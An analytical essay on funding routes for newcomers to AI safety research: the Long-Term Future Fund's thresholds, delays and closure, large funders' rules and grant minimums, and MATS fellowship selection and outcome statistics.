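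For example, suppose the break-even grant costs $25,000 and has a 10% chance of producing a useful researcher. An applicant asks for $75,000, so X is 3. With C set at 10, the choice is between 10 grants like this one and 30 break-even grants, which would produce three useful researchers on average. The applicant therefore needs at least a 30% chance of success, compared with 10% if they had asked for $25,000. These invented numbers show why asking for less could help someone with little evidence in their favor.

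### Doubts about the method

A former manager commented under Bergal's reflections that managers had very little time and so relied heavily on their own networks and other people's impressions, which made known applicants "much more likely to be funded". The fund easily found people in the effective altruism movement and neighbouring communities, but was much less likely to spot promising outsiders. This manager thought the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise.

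Bergal was sceptical because she had tried something like this. Weaker evaluators sometimes recommended rejecting applications that she thought were really good, or missed serious problems. Since she couldn't tell when to trust their summaries, she had to read the whole application herself, and she was already holding up decisions. A reader suggested training junior staff to look for possible harms and passing only the riskier grants to a senior manager. That would probably have suited newcomers' applications well, since few of them could do much harm.

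The managers also disagreed about whether independent research was worth funding. In a question-and-answer session held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), Adam Gleave said that it was hard to do great work alone, and that he wanted to see a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for the applicant. He still saw a use for temporary grants, because employers avoid risky hires when firing people is costly, and so often turn down people who might prove excellent. A period of funded work gives these people something to show an employer. An independent researcher objected that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence of a person's ability. Bergal agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed too, but he didn't want a large share of the field to work alone in the long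 term.

It is hard to say how well the managers chose. When asked in 2023 what had become of people funded to study, one manager said the fund had made only light checks, which suggested the grants were often useful, and was planning a proper review with outside evaluators. The manager also said the fund had been making such grants for only a year or two, but a reader then pointed to one from early 2019. Some grants clearly led to further work. The fund paid one researcher $40,000 every six months for two years, and he and his team published interpretability results that Zhang and colleagues counted among the year's most meaningful advances. A senior figure in the field, who saw a draft of their report, thought similar work by the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable.

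### What the fund would buy at each budget

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund showed donors which projects it would fund at different budgets. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. He and Linchuan Zhang, another manager, picked applications at random from each budget band, and Zhang altered and blended them so that nobody could recognise the applicants. The table shows five of the resulting research stipends, each with the smallest six-month budget at which the fund might have paid it.

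| Six-month budget | Applicant and plan | Request |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science, studying how advanced models fail, for a year in a cheap area | $55,000 |
| $1M | Researcher with a PhD in machine learning, developing a new approach to interpretability for a year | $120,000 |
| $5M | Gifted recent master's graduate, working on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months | $75,000 |
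| $7.5M | PhD graduate in computer science whose earlier grant for study had no substantial results, moving into the theory of goal-directed systems for a year | $85,000 |
| $10M | Junior software engineer, continuing alignment research at a notable institution for six months | $40,000 |

Three of these people have doctorates, so the degree alone doesn't explain the ranking. The theoretical computer scientist came highly recommended and would be cheap to support, while the interpretability researcher wanted more than twice as much money for the same length of time. The computer scientist whose earlier grant had disappointing results would get another only if the fund had plenty of money, so that applicant's track record was probably a disadvantage. The master's graduate, who had less education but would work with a senior researcher, ranked higher.

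The fund warned donors not to read too much into the ranking. Managers scored applications carefully only near the threshold, and the short descriptions left out much of what they knew about each applicant.

In the same post, Zhang described a typical application that the fund would neither obviously accept nor obviously reject. The applicant is finishing or has just finished a degree at a top university, and wants 6 to 12 months' pay to do a research project or to read and think about which risks matter most. A mentor may be excited about the project, but the fund's managers aren't. The applicant has shown some interest in the field and above-average competence, "but nothing exceptional". Zhang thought the median application of this kind was just above 2.0, the fund's threshold until November 2022, and a bit below 2.5, the threshold after that. The fund would therefore probably have rejected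 such an applicant after the change, despite being likely to fund them before it.

### Near misses

Three months later the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of fictional grants that it had very narrowly rejected for lack of money. One manager had also described some recent applications that fell just below the threshold, with the details slightly changed. One applicant wanted $45,000 for nine months of research on lie detectors for language models. This person had two workshop papers, a paper that placed in the top three in a competition at a leading conference, and an earlier grant that had gone fairly well. Another wanted $50,000 to apply theories of agency to existing models, and had an impressive record in theory and a very strong recommendation. A master's graduate in mathematical physics with high grades and a strong reference asked for $5,000 for three months, and the fund rejected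 the application partly because it doubted the research would make progress.

The fund later published another list, of fictional grants close to its threshold for funding. Two were stipends for independent research on language models. One applicant wanted $60,000 for six months of full-time research on deception, and had papers in major machine learning venues and experience of building up a large volunteer programme. The other also had published papers, but had a full-time job in industry and wanted $6,000 to work at weekends on replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs. Their research records look similar, and the main difference is how much time each applicant wanted the fund to pay for. Since both were near the threshold, the managers must have expected much more from the $60,000 project.

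The Long-Term Future Fund did not say which of the two it had accepted. A reader complained about this and asked whether the rejected applicants would have passed if they had asked for 10% to 25% less. The answer could have helped applicants, since they can change a budget much faster than a track record.

The near misses show how high the standard was for anyone asking for several months' pay. Someone with no papers was competing for the last available grants with people who had published at major conferences. A newcomer might still get a small grant like Clymer's, but the fund could reject even a $5,000 request from a strong graduate.

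### How the threshold followed the money

The fund smoothed its spending over a few months but generally did not save donations from good years for bad ones. When donations rose, it planned to lower its funding threshold and look for more applications. When they fell, it raised the threshold or sent applicants elsewhere. One reason was that donors had complained in 2018 about funds leaving their money unspent. The policy also made an applicant's chances depend heavily on when they applied.

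The Long-Term Future Fund made its sharpest change after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had paid for a large grantmaking programme, collapsed in November 2022. It raised its threshold for making grants from 2.0 to 2.5, which its managers estimated would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

In spring 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month, and on 3 July it had $992,871 left. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its funding threshold. In August EA Funds appealed for about $2.7 million for the fund over six months, about $2 million more than it expected to receive. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million paid for about ten person-years of career transitions and independent research, so the missing $2 million would have paid for about 20.

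The threshold peaked around September 2023. Open Philanthropy had offered to add $2 for every $1 the public gave, up to $3.5 million, and donors gave enough to claim the full amount. By spring 2024 the threshold had returned to about its early 2023 level.

This lowered applicants' chances, according to the payout reports. From January 2022 to April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections. For May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported 19.3% (159 of 825 applications), or 23.7% excluding desk rejections. The share of applications desk-rejected fell from about 25% to 19%, so the acceptance rate dropped because managers rejected a larger share of the applications they considered in full. Worse applications probably don't explain the drop, because in August 2023 the managers thought the quality was unusually high. The higher acceptance rate of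 the earlier period was not normal for the fund, which made 34 grants from 211 applications (16%) in 2020.

### Whether to fund juniors when money is short

*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), a post by a researcher living on one of the fund's grants, concluded that grants for study and for junior people now made "a lot less sense". For years, grantmakers had told this researcher that they had money left over after funding every project they liked. Extra money was then best spent on training and recruiting new researchers. Once there were more good projects than the money could cover, a grant to train a beginner meant refusing someone who could already do the work. The post also advised applicants to ask for less.

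This reasoning is sound if the shortage lasts. But training takes time, so its value depends on how much money the field will have when the trainee is ready to use it. The post did not claim to know whether the shortage was temporary. AI safety funders expected to give far more in 2026 than they had in 2025, and by then someone who began studying in 2023 would have had three years' experience. In hindsight, the field probably trained too few people in 2023, though the managers could not have known how much money was coming.

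One commenter doubted that money was the main constraint on small grants. By their count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022 with a median of $239,000, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 with a median of $19,000. A small grant may take nearly as much work to assess as a large one, so an organisation might find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Another commenter thought the real division was between people grantmakers knew and people they didn't. Well-known people could start organisations, while unknown people had a better chance if they asked for a small grant as independent researchers.

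Juniors needed mentors as well as money. An alignment researcher who was asked whom the fund should support thought that most people who could get into any machine learning PhD programme would qualify, as long as they were motivated, worked full-time and had good mentors. But the researcher thought there were too few mentors and that they took the strongest candidates, so the weaker ones went without and were not worth funding. If this is right, lowering the threshold would have produced fewer useful researchers than the number of extra grants suggests.

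### Complaints about delay

The median wait was 29 days, but some applicants waited far longer. Bergal gave a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, though she warned that this figure was unstable. When the fund announced in August 2023 that it had put grants on hold, one reader said they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice in the four months since, and heard nothing. A manager apologised and said an explanation should have just reached them. Another reader had spoken to an applicant who had never been told about the hold and now suspected that it affected their grant.

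Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame and apologised to applicants. She thought the fund was badly set up for the number of applications it now received. Part-time managers with no formal boss found it hard to keep to deadlines. Rolling applications made this worse because each one had its own deadline, whereas managers could previously set aside one busy period for each round. The collapse of FTX then brought in more applications, made each decision harder and left at least one manager overwhelmed by its consequences.

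Bergal assigned applications, tracked deadlines and checked other managers' decisions. New managers needed more of her time than experienced ones, and managers left often. In 2023 she changed the application form to warn that the fund might miss a stated deadline and to suggest applying to other funders as well.

She considered returning to fixed rounds, or giving each manager a budget to spend independently, but left those changes to her successor and concentrated on hiring. Recruiting was hard because the people she wanted usually preferred to continue their own work, and she wasn't convinced they should give it up for the job. By spring 2024 Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time, focusing on the Long-Term Future Fund.

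### The closure in August 2026

The fund made 20 grants in 2025, by Manifund's estimate, compared with 141 in the 11 months to March 2024. In August 2026 the managers decided to close it. Parikh gave his reasons in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, adding that other managers might not share all of them.

When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several funders had large programmes for technical research, policy and career transitions, so the fund was less needed. The managers also had other projects that they thought might achieve more. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share applications. Parikh's doubts about full-time grantmaking, which leaves little time for research or building organisations, also played a part. The fund had relied on part-time managers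 partly for this reason, and had put up with slow answers as a result.

The legal burden matters most to independent researchers. Most of the fund's grants caused CEA no difficulty, but many of those that Parikh was most excited about were legally complex or put CEA's reputation at risk. His examples included grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics. These complex or risky grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit what CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working that way. An applicant could therefore miss out on funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

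The fund still had about $3.7 million, roughly three times what it had given in all of 2025, so it did not close for lack of money. About $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round, with the old managers making the final decisions. Lightcone waived its 5% fee on this money. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said favouritism was the greater risk, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

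The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds set up as a replacement with a new full-time team. Parikh did not want to pass on the old name, because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and the new team did not have one yet. The new team needed money to start making grants and build a record, so the old fund gave it some, as it had for people with no past work.

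Some donors also had to make new plans. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, runs a fund for reducing catastrophic risks. The organization's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that since 2023 it had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund at Longview Philanthropy to decide where that money should go, but both were closing.

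Applicants who were still waiting did not have to reapply if they had let the fund share their applications. The fund had already passed nearly all of these applications to Lightcone Commons, and it could send promising ones to the Transformative AI Fund, including some it had decided not to support itself. Applicants who had refused permission could still get some of the money set aside for existing applicants, and the managers promised everyone an answer.

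## Large funders: Coefficient Giving, the Alignment Project and FAR.AI

The large programmes that made the Long-Term Future Fund less needed have far more money than it ever did, but whether a newcomer can get any of it depends on each programme's rules. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had a programme that paid people to study before they had produced any research. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute, took applications from newcomers but expected evidence that they could do the work. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit that also makes grants, considered only people nominated by experts.

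### Paying people to change career

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* was open to people in any country and at any career stage, from undergraduates to professors who wanted a sabbatical. Applicants could be preparing for any career that might reduce global catastrophic risks, though the funder was most interested in risks from AI and biology. The grants paid for degrees, unpaid internships, online courses, professional certificates and independent study. The funder's examples of suitable applicants included a recent physics PhD who wanted six months to learn machine learning and try some interpretability projects.

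Applicants sent a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a two-page CV, their university transcripts and answers to a few other questions. Some also had a short video interview. The main requirements did not include a paper or a work sample. Applicants had to explain how the activity would lead to a useful career and how that career would reduce the risk. The plan could be uncertain, or even unlikely to work, as long as the applicant had thought about it critically and in reasonable detail.

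The funder also wanted its money to make a difference, so it might turn down promising applicants who had equivalent support from elsewhere. An earlier grant, which tends to reassure other funders, could therefore lead this one to reject an applicant.

Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft who had taken a BlueDot course. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning and a summer of preparation, and she later joined the AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai had co-founded a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator. He planned to spend three to six months on introductory projects in AI safety, but dropped them when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship that became a full-time job. Robi Rahman was finishing a master's degree at Harvard and used his grant for four months of part-time study and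 internships. Cecil Abungu used a grant in 2020 to move from constitutional law to AI governance, and a second grant supported his doctorate at Cambridge.

A funder naturally chooses successes for a page like this, so the four cases don't show how often the grants worked. They are a better guide to who could get one. The recipients were new to AI safety, but most had ties to a well-known employer, investor or university. Cai estimated that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant, but someone with no savings and a weaker CV might never have made the move without one.

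In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began assessing these applications jointly with BlueDot, at first for "the next several weeks", but kept the final decision. BlueDot's takeover in September should cut the wait from the six weeks Coefficient Giving aimed for to about two. But BlueDot generally does not pay for postgraduate degrees, so people who need one before any employer will consider them have lost a source of funding. BlueDot would probably refuse Souly's request and Abungu's second one.

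### Coefficient Giving's research calls

Coefficient Giving asked more of applicants when it was paying for results. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside roughly $40 million for technical research in 21 areas, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. The funder deliberately made the first step easy, asking for a 300-word expression of interest. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and graduate students were eligible.

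Applicants who passed this stage sent a research plan, a timeline, a budget and a description of their organisation. For a small grant, these and a short video call would usually be enough. For a larger one, the funder wanted to discuss its main doubts at more length. It recommended taking no more than six weeks to write the full proposal, and aimed to decide on it within about two months. An applicant who took all six weeks would wait about four months for a decision, including the two weeks for a first reply, and legal checks would follow before any payment.

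An applicant's chances also depended on the subject. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for three areas on the list: more transparent designs for AI models, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. These choices help a funder stay within what it can judge, but the high bar probably disadvantaged independent researchers most, because conceptual work is the easiest kind to do alone, without a laboratory or a computing budget.

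Coefficient Giving has also run calls for work other than research, including one for "capacity-building", which mostly means helping people enter the field or supporting those already in it. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, puts the average grant at around $300,000 and the usual decision time at up to three months. Individuals could apply for small grants, but only for capacity-building projects.

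### The Alignment Project's first round

The Alignment Project opened for applications on 30 July 2025 and received more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. Most of the rejections therefore came before the shortlist.

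Assessors had little time for that stage. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline on 10 September and the shortlist. At an hour per application, 800 applications would take 20 people a full working week. Some applications must have come in early and the schedule may have slipped, but nobody could have looked closely at every applicant. A list of publications is one of the few kinds of evidence an assessor can review in minutes.

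Unaffiliated people could apply to the Alignment Project, but the rules on this were confusing. The AI Security Institute's application page invited "independent teams" from anywhere in the world. However, the institute's formal rule, in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), restricted applications to people affiliated with an organisation, and defined affiliation as an employment contract lasting as long as the grant. This excluded most doctoral students as lead applicants. The institute then added answers from a webinar, in which it welcomed independent researchers and said it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money.

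Lacking a track record was a more serious obstacle than lacking an employer. The AI Security Institute, when asked about career changers with little research experience, said that evidence of having delivered work in the field was important and that approval was "less likely" without it. Applications had to pass all five of its criteria, one of which covered the team's expertise, experience and track record. The grant also could not pay for training, because the institute expected teams to have the necessary skills already.

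The institute's announcement doesn't give the number of unaffiliated winners. The three projects it describes are from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the prominent computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, from a group led by economists at Yale and MIT, and from two researchers at Stanford. The institute probably chose to advertise its best-known grantees, so some of the other 57 projects may be from independent researchers.

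Each shortlisted applicant worked for about four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped them improve the plan and budget but had no vote on the result. This is close to the strong vetting that *How to turn money into AI safety?* proposed, and it gives newcomers a chance to fix a weak proposal. But only about one applicant in eight was shortlisted, and the rest received no individual feedback.

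The institute planned to give its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025, at most ten weeks after the deadline. The British government announced the winners on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It timed the announcement for the last day of an AI summit in India, so winners may well have heard earlier. They then had to wait for the money, because the institute normally paid monthly in arrears and only after recipients had reported on their progress. A university can cover a salary for a month or two until the grant arrives, but an independent researcher with little savings may be unable to start.

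Some of the money arrived after the experts had reviewed the proposals. The fund had £15 million at the start of the round and £27 million by the end, including $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) from OpenAI. OpenAI explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant lets the existing process fund more "already-vetted" projects. The average project received about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would cover roughly 12 of them. Adding money this way takes a donor very little time, but it doesn't help the roughly 700 applicants rejected at the first stage. OpenAI calls this work independent because it takes place outside the leading AI companies, and much of it is supported by a university or nonprofit.

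The AI Security Institute promised a second round for summer 2026 but did not hold one. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and said to expect further academic grant programmes. The institute's earlier Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to the institute's *Grants*, only researchers at academic institutions and nonprofits are eligible for that fund, which excludes the unaffiliated people whom the Alignment Project had welcomed.

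### Nomination at FAR.AI

FAR.AI received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to make grants to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* explains that, because of "limited evaluation capacity", the organisation funds only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. The recipients of the four grants it lists are all at universities: Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. FAR.AI also said it would launch open calls soon, but it had not done so by June 2026.

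Nomination makes a reference compulsory, and it saves the funder a lot of work because the expert has already seen the person's research. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 unknown applicants would do useful work. Suppose experts know 40 of the 1,000, and nominate 15 who would do useful work and 3 who would not. The funder then has only 18 people to consider, 83% of whom would do useful work, but it misses the other 85 applicants who would have done useful work.

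These numbers are invented, but real nominators must also choose from people they have met or whose work they have read. Doctoral students meet potential nominators through their supervisors and at conferences. Someone teaching themselves at home may have to publish something impressive before any nominator notices them, and by then they have a track record.

### The fixed cost of a grant

A newcomer's first grant tends to be smaller than these funders' usual minimum. The graduate in the Long-Term Future Fund example needed $42,000 for six months. Open Philanthropy's technical grants typically started at $50,000, and the Alignment Project's minimum of £50,000 is about $67,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Schmidt Sciences, a large science funder, let individual researchers apply to its 2026 call on interpretability, but the minimum grant was $300,000 (*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability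 (2026)*).

The likely reason is that much of the work on a grant is the same whatever its size. Someone has to read the proposal, talk to the applicant, check who they are, draw up an agreement, send the money and read the reports. The Alignment Project's checks, for example, covered legal registration, financial viability and money laundering. FAR.AI says it is selective because its capacity is limited, but for the other two funders this explanation is an inference from how they work.

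The table compares two ways of giving away $1.8 million, about the size of Coefficient Giving's average grant in 2025. The hours and the staff cost of $100 an hour are illustrative.

| | One grant of $1.8M | 36 grants of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the applicant and project | 130 hours | 540 hours (15 each) |
| Legal checks, payment and reports | 20 hours | 360 hours (10 each) |
| Total staff time | 150 hours | 900 hours |
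| Staff cost | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| Staff cost as a share of the grants | 0.8% | 5% |
| Money given per hour of staff time | $12,000 | $2,000 |

How much this matters depends on whether the funder can hire. If it can find good grantmakers at $100 an hour, the small grants cost only $75,000 more to make, and they are worthwhile if they do about 4% more good per dollar. If it can't hire anyone and has plenty of money, time spent on small grants is taken from large ones, so the small grants would have to do six times as much good per dollar. Large funders are probably closer to the second case, since the field is short of grantmakers.

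Funders can also reduce the hours they spend on each grant. If a short form and a single call cut this to 8 hours, the small grants would have to do slightly less than twice as much good per dollar. A funder might reasonably expect that from a promising beginner. Open Philanthropy's lighter process for small grants was a step in this direction.

Paying individuals adds further complications, so funders often pay an organisation instead. The Alignment Project signed its agreements only with a host organisation, which received the money and passed it on to any outside collaborators at its own risk. This resembles fiscal sponsorship. It shifts work from the funder to the host, which may charge for it. Open Philanthropy limited such overheads to 10% of a project's direct costs, or $5,000 on direct costs of $50,000.

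### Whether large funders should make small grants

One argument for making only large grants is that specialists can handle the small ones. In the example above, Coefficient Giving could spend 150 hours on one grant to an organisation like BlueDot, which would then make 36 small ones. The specialist would still have to spend the 900 hours, but it would see many similar applications and should get quicker at judging them. Large grants can also pay for fellowships and research groups with room for beginners.

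Delegation fails if the specialist has too few evaluators, as FAR.AI did even with $12 million to give away. Delegation also leaves applicants with fewer chances. Before their programmes merged, an applicant refused by BlueDot could go to Coefficient Giving for a second opinion. Now BlueDot decides for both, so its mistakes are harder to correct.

High minimums also distort what people ask for. An applicant who needs $30,000 has to plan a bigger project, join someone else's or apply elsewhere. A funder with a $50,000 minimum cannot offer the $10,000 trial grant described earlier. Open Philanthropy did offer quick funding for computing costs, but it didn't cover living expenses.

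The case for delegation still seems better, provided the specialists have enough staff. Giving away $10 million a year in $50,000 grants means making 200 grants. At 25 hours per grant, the figure in the table, that takes 5,000 hours, or about three people working full-time. BlueDot expects to give roughly $10 million in 2026, some of it Coefficient Giving's money. Doubling that would cost about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year, but the three extra grantmakers would be hard to find.

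## Fellowships and contests in place of a track record

Large funders can also reach beginners by paying for a fellowship. The organisation that runs it chooses the fellows, and a few months later each fellow has evidence a grantmaker can check: a finished project, a mentor who can describe how they work, and their selection from among many applicants. Strong references helped four MATS fellows get a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023.

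Graduates differ on what helps them most. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and got 72 replies. Asked how the programme had helped them in job applications, 49% named research or technical skills and 38% named "legible career capital", meaning credentials that an employer can recognise. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* summarises a later survey of 123 alumni, in which connections and a stronger CV came ahead of skills. These are graduates' own impressions, but the later result suggests that a fellowship helps partly by giving them a credential.

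Completing a fellowship doesn't replace having a published paper. After the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows told MATS that their biggest remaining obstacles were their publication record and funding. Papers also tend to come out long after a fellowship ends. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, 14% of 87 fellows from the ninth cohort had a publication about six months later, compared with 62% of 42 fellows from the sixth cohort after roughly two years.

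### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes two stages for the winter 2027 programme. Applicants first choose broad research areas. Those who progress apply to as many "streams" as they like, each a research agenda led by one or more mentors. MATS may send its own questions to an applicant's references. Streams and applicants rank each other, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to produce a single offer. Applications closed on 6 September 2026, offers go out by mid-November and fellows start on 19 January, so successful applicants have to support themselves by other means for more than four months after the deadline.

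The most detailed figures are for summer 2026 and come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis the programme used to plan its next intake.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an invitation to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
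| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Competition has increased. MATS expected to take 80 fellows for winter 2024–25, and its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 878 completed applications for that cohort, an expected acceptance rate of about 9%.

Language models did much of MATS's early filtering in 2026. One screened out people who clearly fell short, and others scored the rest against written rules. For experimental research, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS welcomes people with no AI safety experience, but the formula multiplied the research score by 1.0 for experience that directly matched the streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. An applicant with the same mark on all three parts would therefore score 20% lower with distant experience than with directly matching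 experience.

Applying takes a lot of unpaid time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), a rejected candidate, recorded spending 22 hours on MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. If all 519 people who reached a test or interview in summer 2026 spent as long, they spent about 11,400 hours in total, or roughly six years of full-time work, competing for 126 places.

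MATS (2026) found that in three earlier cohorts, applicants with high scores on the coding test were more likely to get in, but among those who got in, the score had almost no relation to their mentors' later ratings. The test may still be useful, because most of the weakest scorers never got in and nobody knows how they would have done. In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS cautions about a similar comparison that correlations among people who have already passed a selection understate what a test can predict.

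Everything in the application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in those three cohorts, with between 37 and 58 fellows compared in each. Publication record was the most consistent predictor of the ratings, even though MATS is open to people without one.

### Stipend, extension and residency

MATS pays fellows $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the full 12 weeks, and provides housing, travel, office space and weekday meals. It also pays for computing, up to $16,000 a month for technical work. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and usually see a research manager weekly too. They submit a research plan midway and present their results at the end. Of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have come without a stipend.

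A fellow with a strong project and a mentor's endorsement can then apply for a further 6 or 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply get it. MATS also relies on a double-blind review of the fellow's work. In autumn 2026, MATS set the extension stipend at $7,680 a month. Six months of that comes to about $46,000, slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund would have paid the graduate in the earlier example. Nearly all the risk of rejection is therefore in the initial application, and a newcomer who gets into MATS has a good chance of nine to fifteen months' income without having to persuade any other funder.

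In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a separate residency that takes up to 30 people a year. Applicants don't need a doctorate, an extensive publication record or a background in AI safety. MATS says it judges the "quality and seriousness" of their work, so they still need some work to show.

### Acceptance rates elsewhere

MATS is not unusually hard to get into. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3%, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish one this year, according to an estimate from May 2026. That is more than the roughly 1,400 people Abramovitch counted as working full-time on AI safety, although his count was probably too low. The estimate of graduates may count some people more than once, because fellows often go through several programmes. One dataset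 of alumni contains 13 links between MATS and SPAR, a research programme with a lower bar, and 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp.

Low acceptance rates also exaggerate how many people end up with nothing, because the same people apply to many programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten fellowships has a 26% chance of getting into at least one. The true figure for most people is probably lower, because if one programme rejects an applicant for lack of research experience, others often will too.

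It isn't clear what limits the number of places. For winter 2024–25, MATS had 87 would-be mentors who asked for a total of 223 fellows, nearly three times as many as it had room for. More money and office space would have helped there. But many fellowships don't fill all their places, presumably because selectors think the remaining applicants aren't good enough. If that judgement is as unreliable as the MATS data suggest, some of the empty places could have gone to people who would have done well.

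### What the 80% figure can show

MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. It also says that 10% co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active.

Earlier figures of this kind are uncertain because they leave out many alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, though 29% were doing so independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%, depending on what the others were doing. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers alumni of several programmes and also reports around 80%, but it includes only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and people who left the field have less reason to list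 it.

Even an accurate count of fellows who later work in AI safety would not show how much the programme achieved. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and 80 of them go on to work in the field. If 75 would have done so anyway, the fellowship added five people, but if only 20 would have, it added 60. MATS picks people who already look likely to succeed, so its figure would probably be high even if the 12-week programme made little difference.

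Fellows' own guesses about what they would have done without the programme are mixed. In 2023, half of the summer fellows told MATS that without it they might have spent the summer doing research independently, and 46% said they might have studied on their own. But in the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure may overstate the programme's effect, because it includes people who answered only "possibly" and because people who have just had a good experience may overrate its importance.

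Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has argued that fellows should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a city where the field is concentrated and hope to find a mentor. That is a fairer test than comparing fellows with people who do nothing. MATS could now make a cleaner comparison, because in summer 2026 the streams ranked 63 people who went on the waiting list without an offer. Those who never get a place should resemble the last people admitted, so the difference between the two groups after a few years would be much better evidence than the 80%.

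Whoever pays for a fellowship such as MATS needs to know whether it makes people capable or only identifies those who already are, because identifying them could be done for less than three months' salary and housing. A grantmaker reading a former fellow's application needs to know this less, because the fellow is a good bet either way.

### Whether the threshold only moves

Applicants to a fellowship that looks for evidence of ability still have to meet a threshold. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in summer 2026, streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. They ranked 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI, which was below average. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of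 returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers.

Some of this reflects real differences in ability. People with a referee in the field have often done research there already, and in the analysis, references added only modestly to what the rest of the application showed. Returning applicants may have spent the year learning. But a beginner who knows nobody in AI safety is at a disadvantage here too. The fellowship also looks harder to get than the grant it might replace. MATS accepted 5.7% of applications in summer 2026, while the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19.3% in 2023–24, when money was tight. The two pools differ, so MATS may not have the higher standard, but the gap gives little support to the idea that fellowships are an easy first step.

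The best argument for fellowships is that they take less extra work to assess people. To know an applicant as well as a mentor does, a grantmaker would have to spend at least 12 hours talking to them over three months. The mentor spends that time anyway and gets research out of it. Any later funder can then get the mentor's opinion by phone. A fellowship therefore combines strong vetting with a trial grant.

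This reply is right about the people who get in, but MATS produced very little evidence that anyone else can use about the 2,077 applicants who did not get in for summer 2026. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), a founder of Apollo Research complained that fellowships were turning away people who could probably contribute, and guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The founder had just started an organisation and admitted the bias. The range is wide because the number of capable people depends on how much training one is willing to give.

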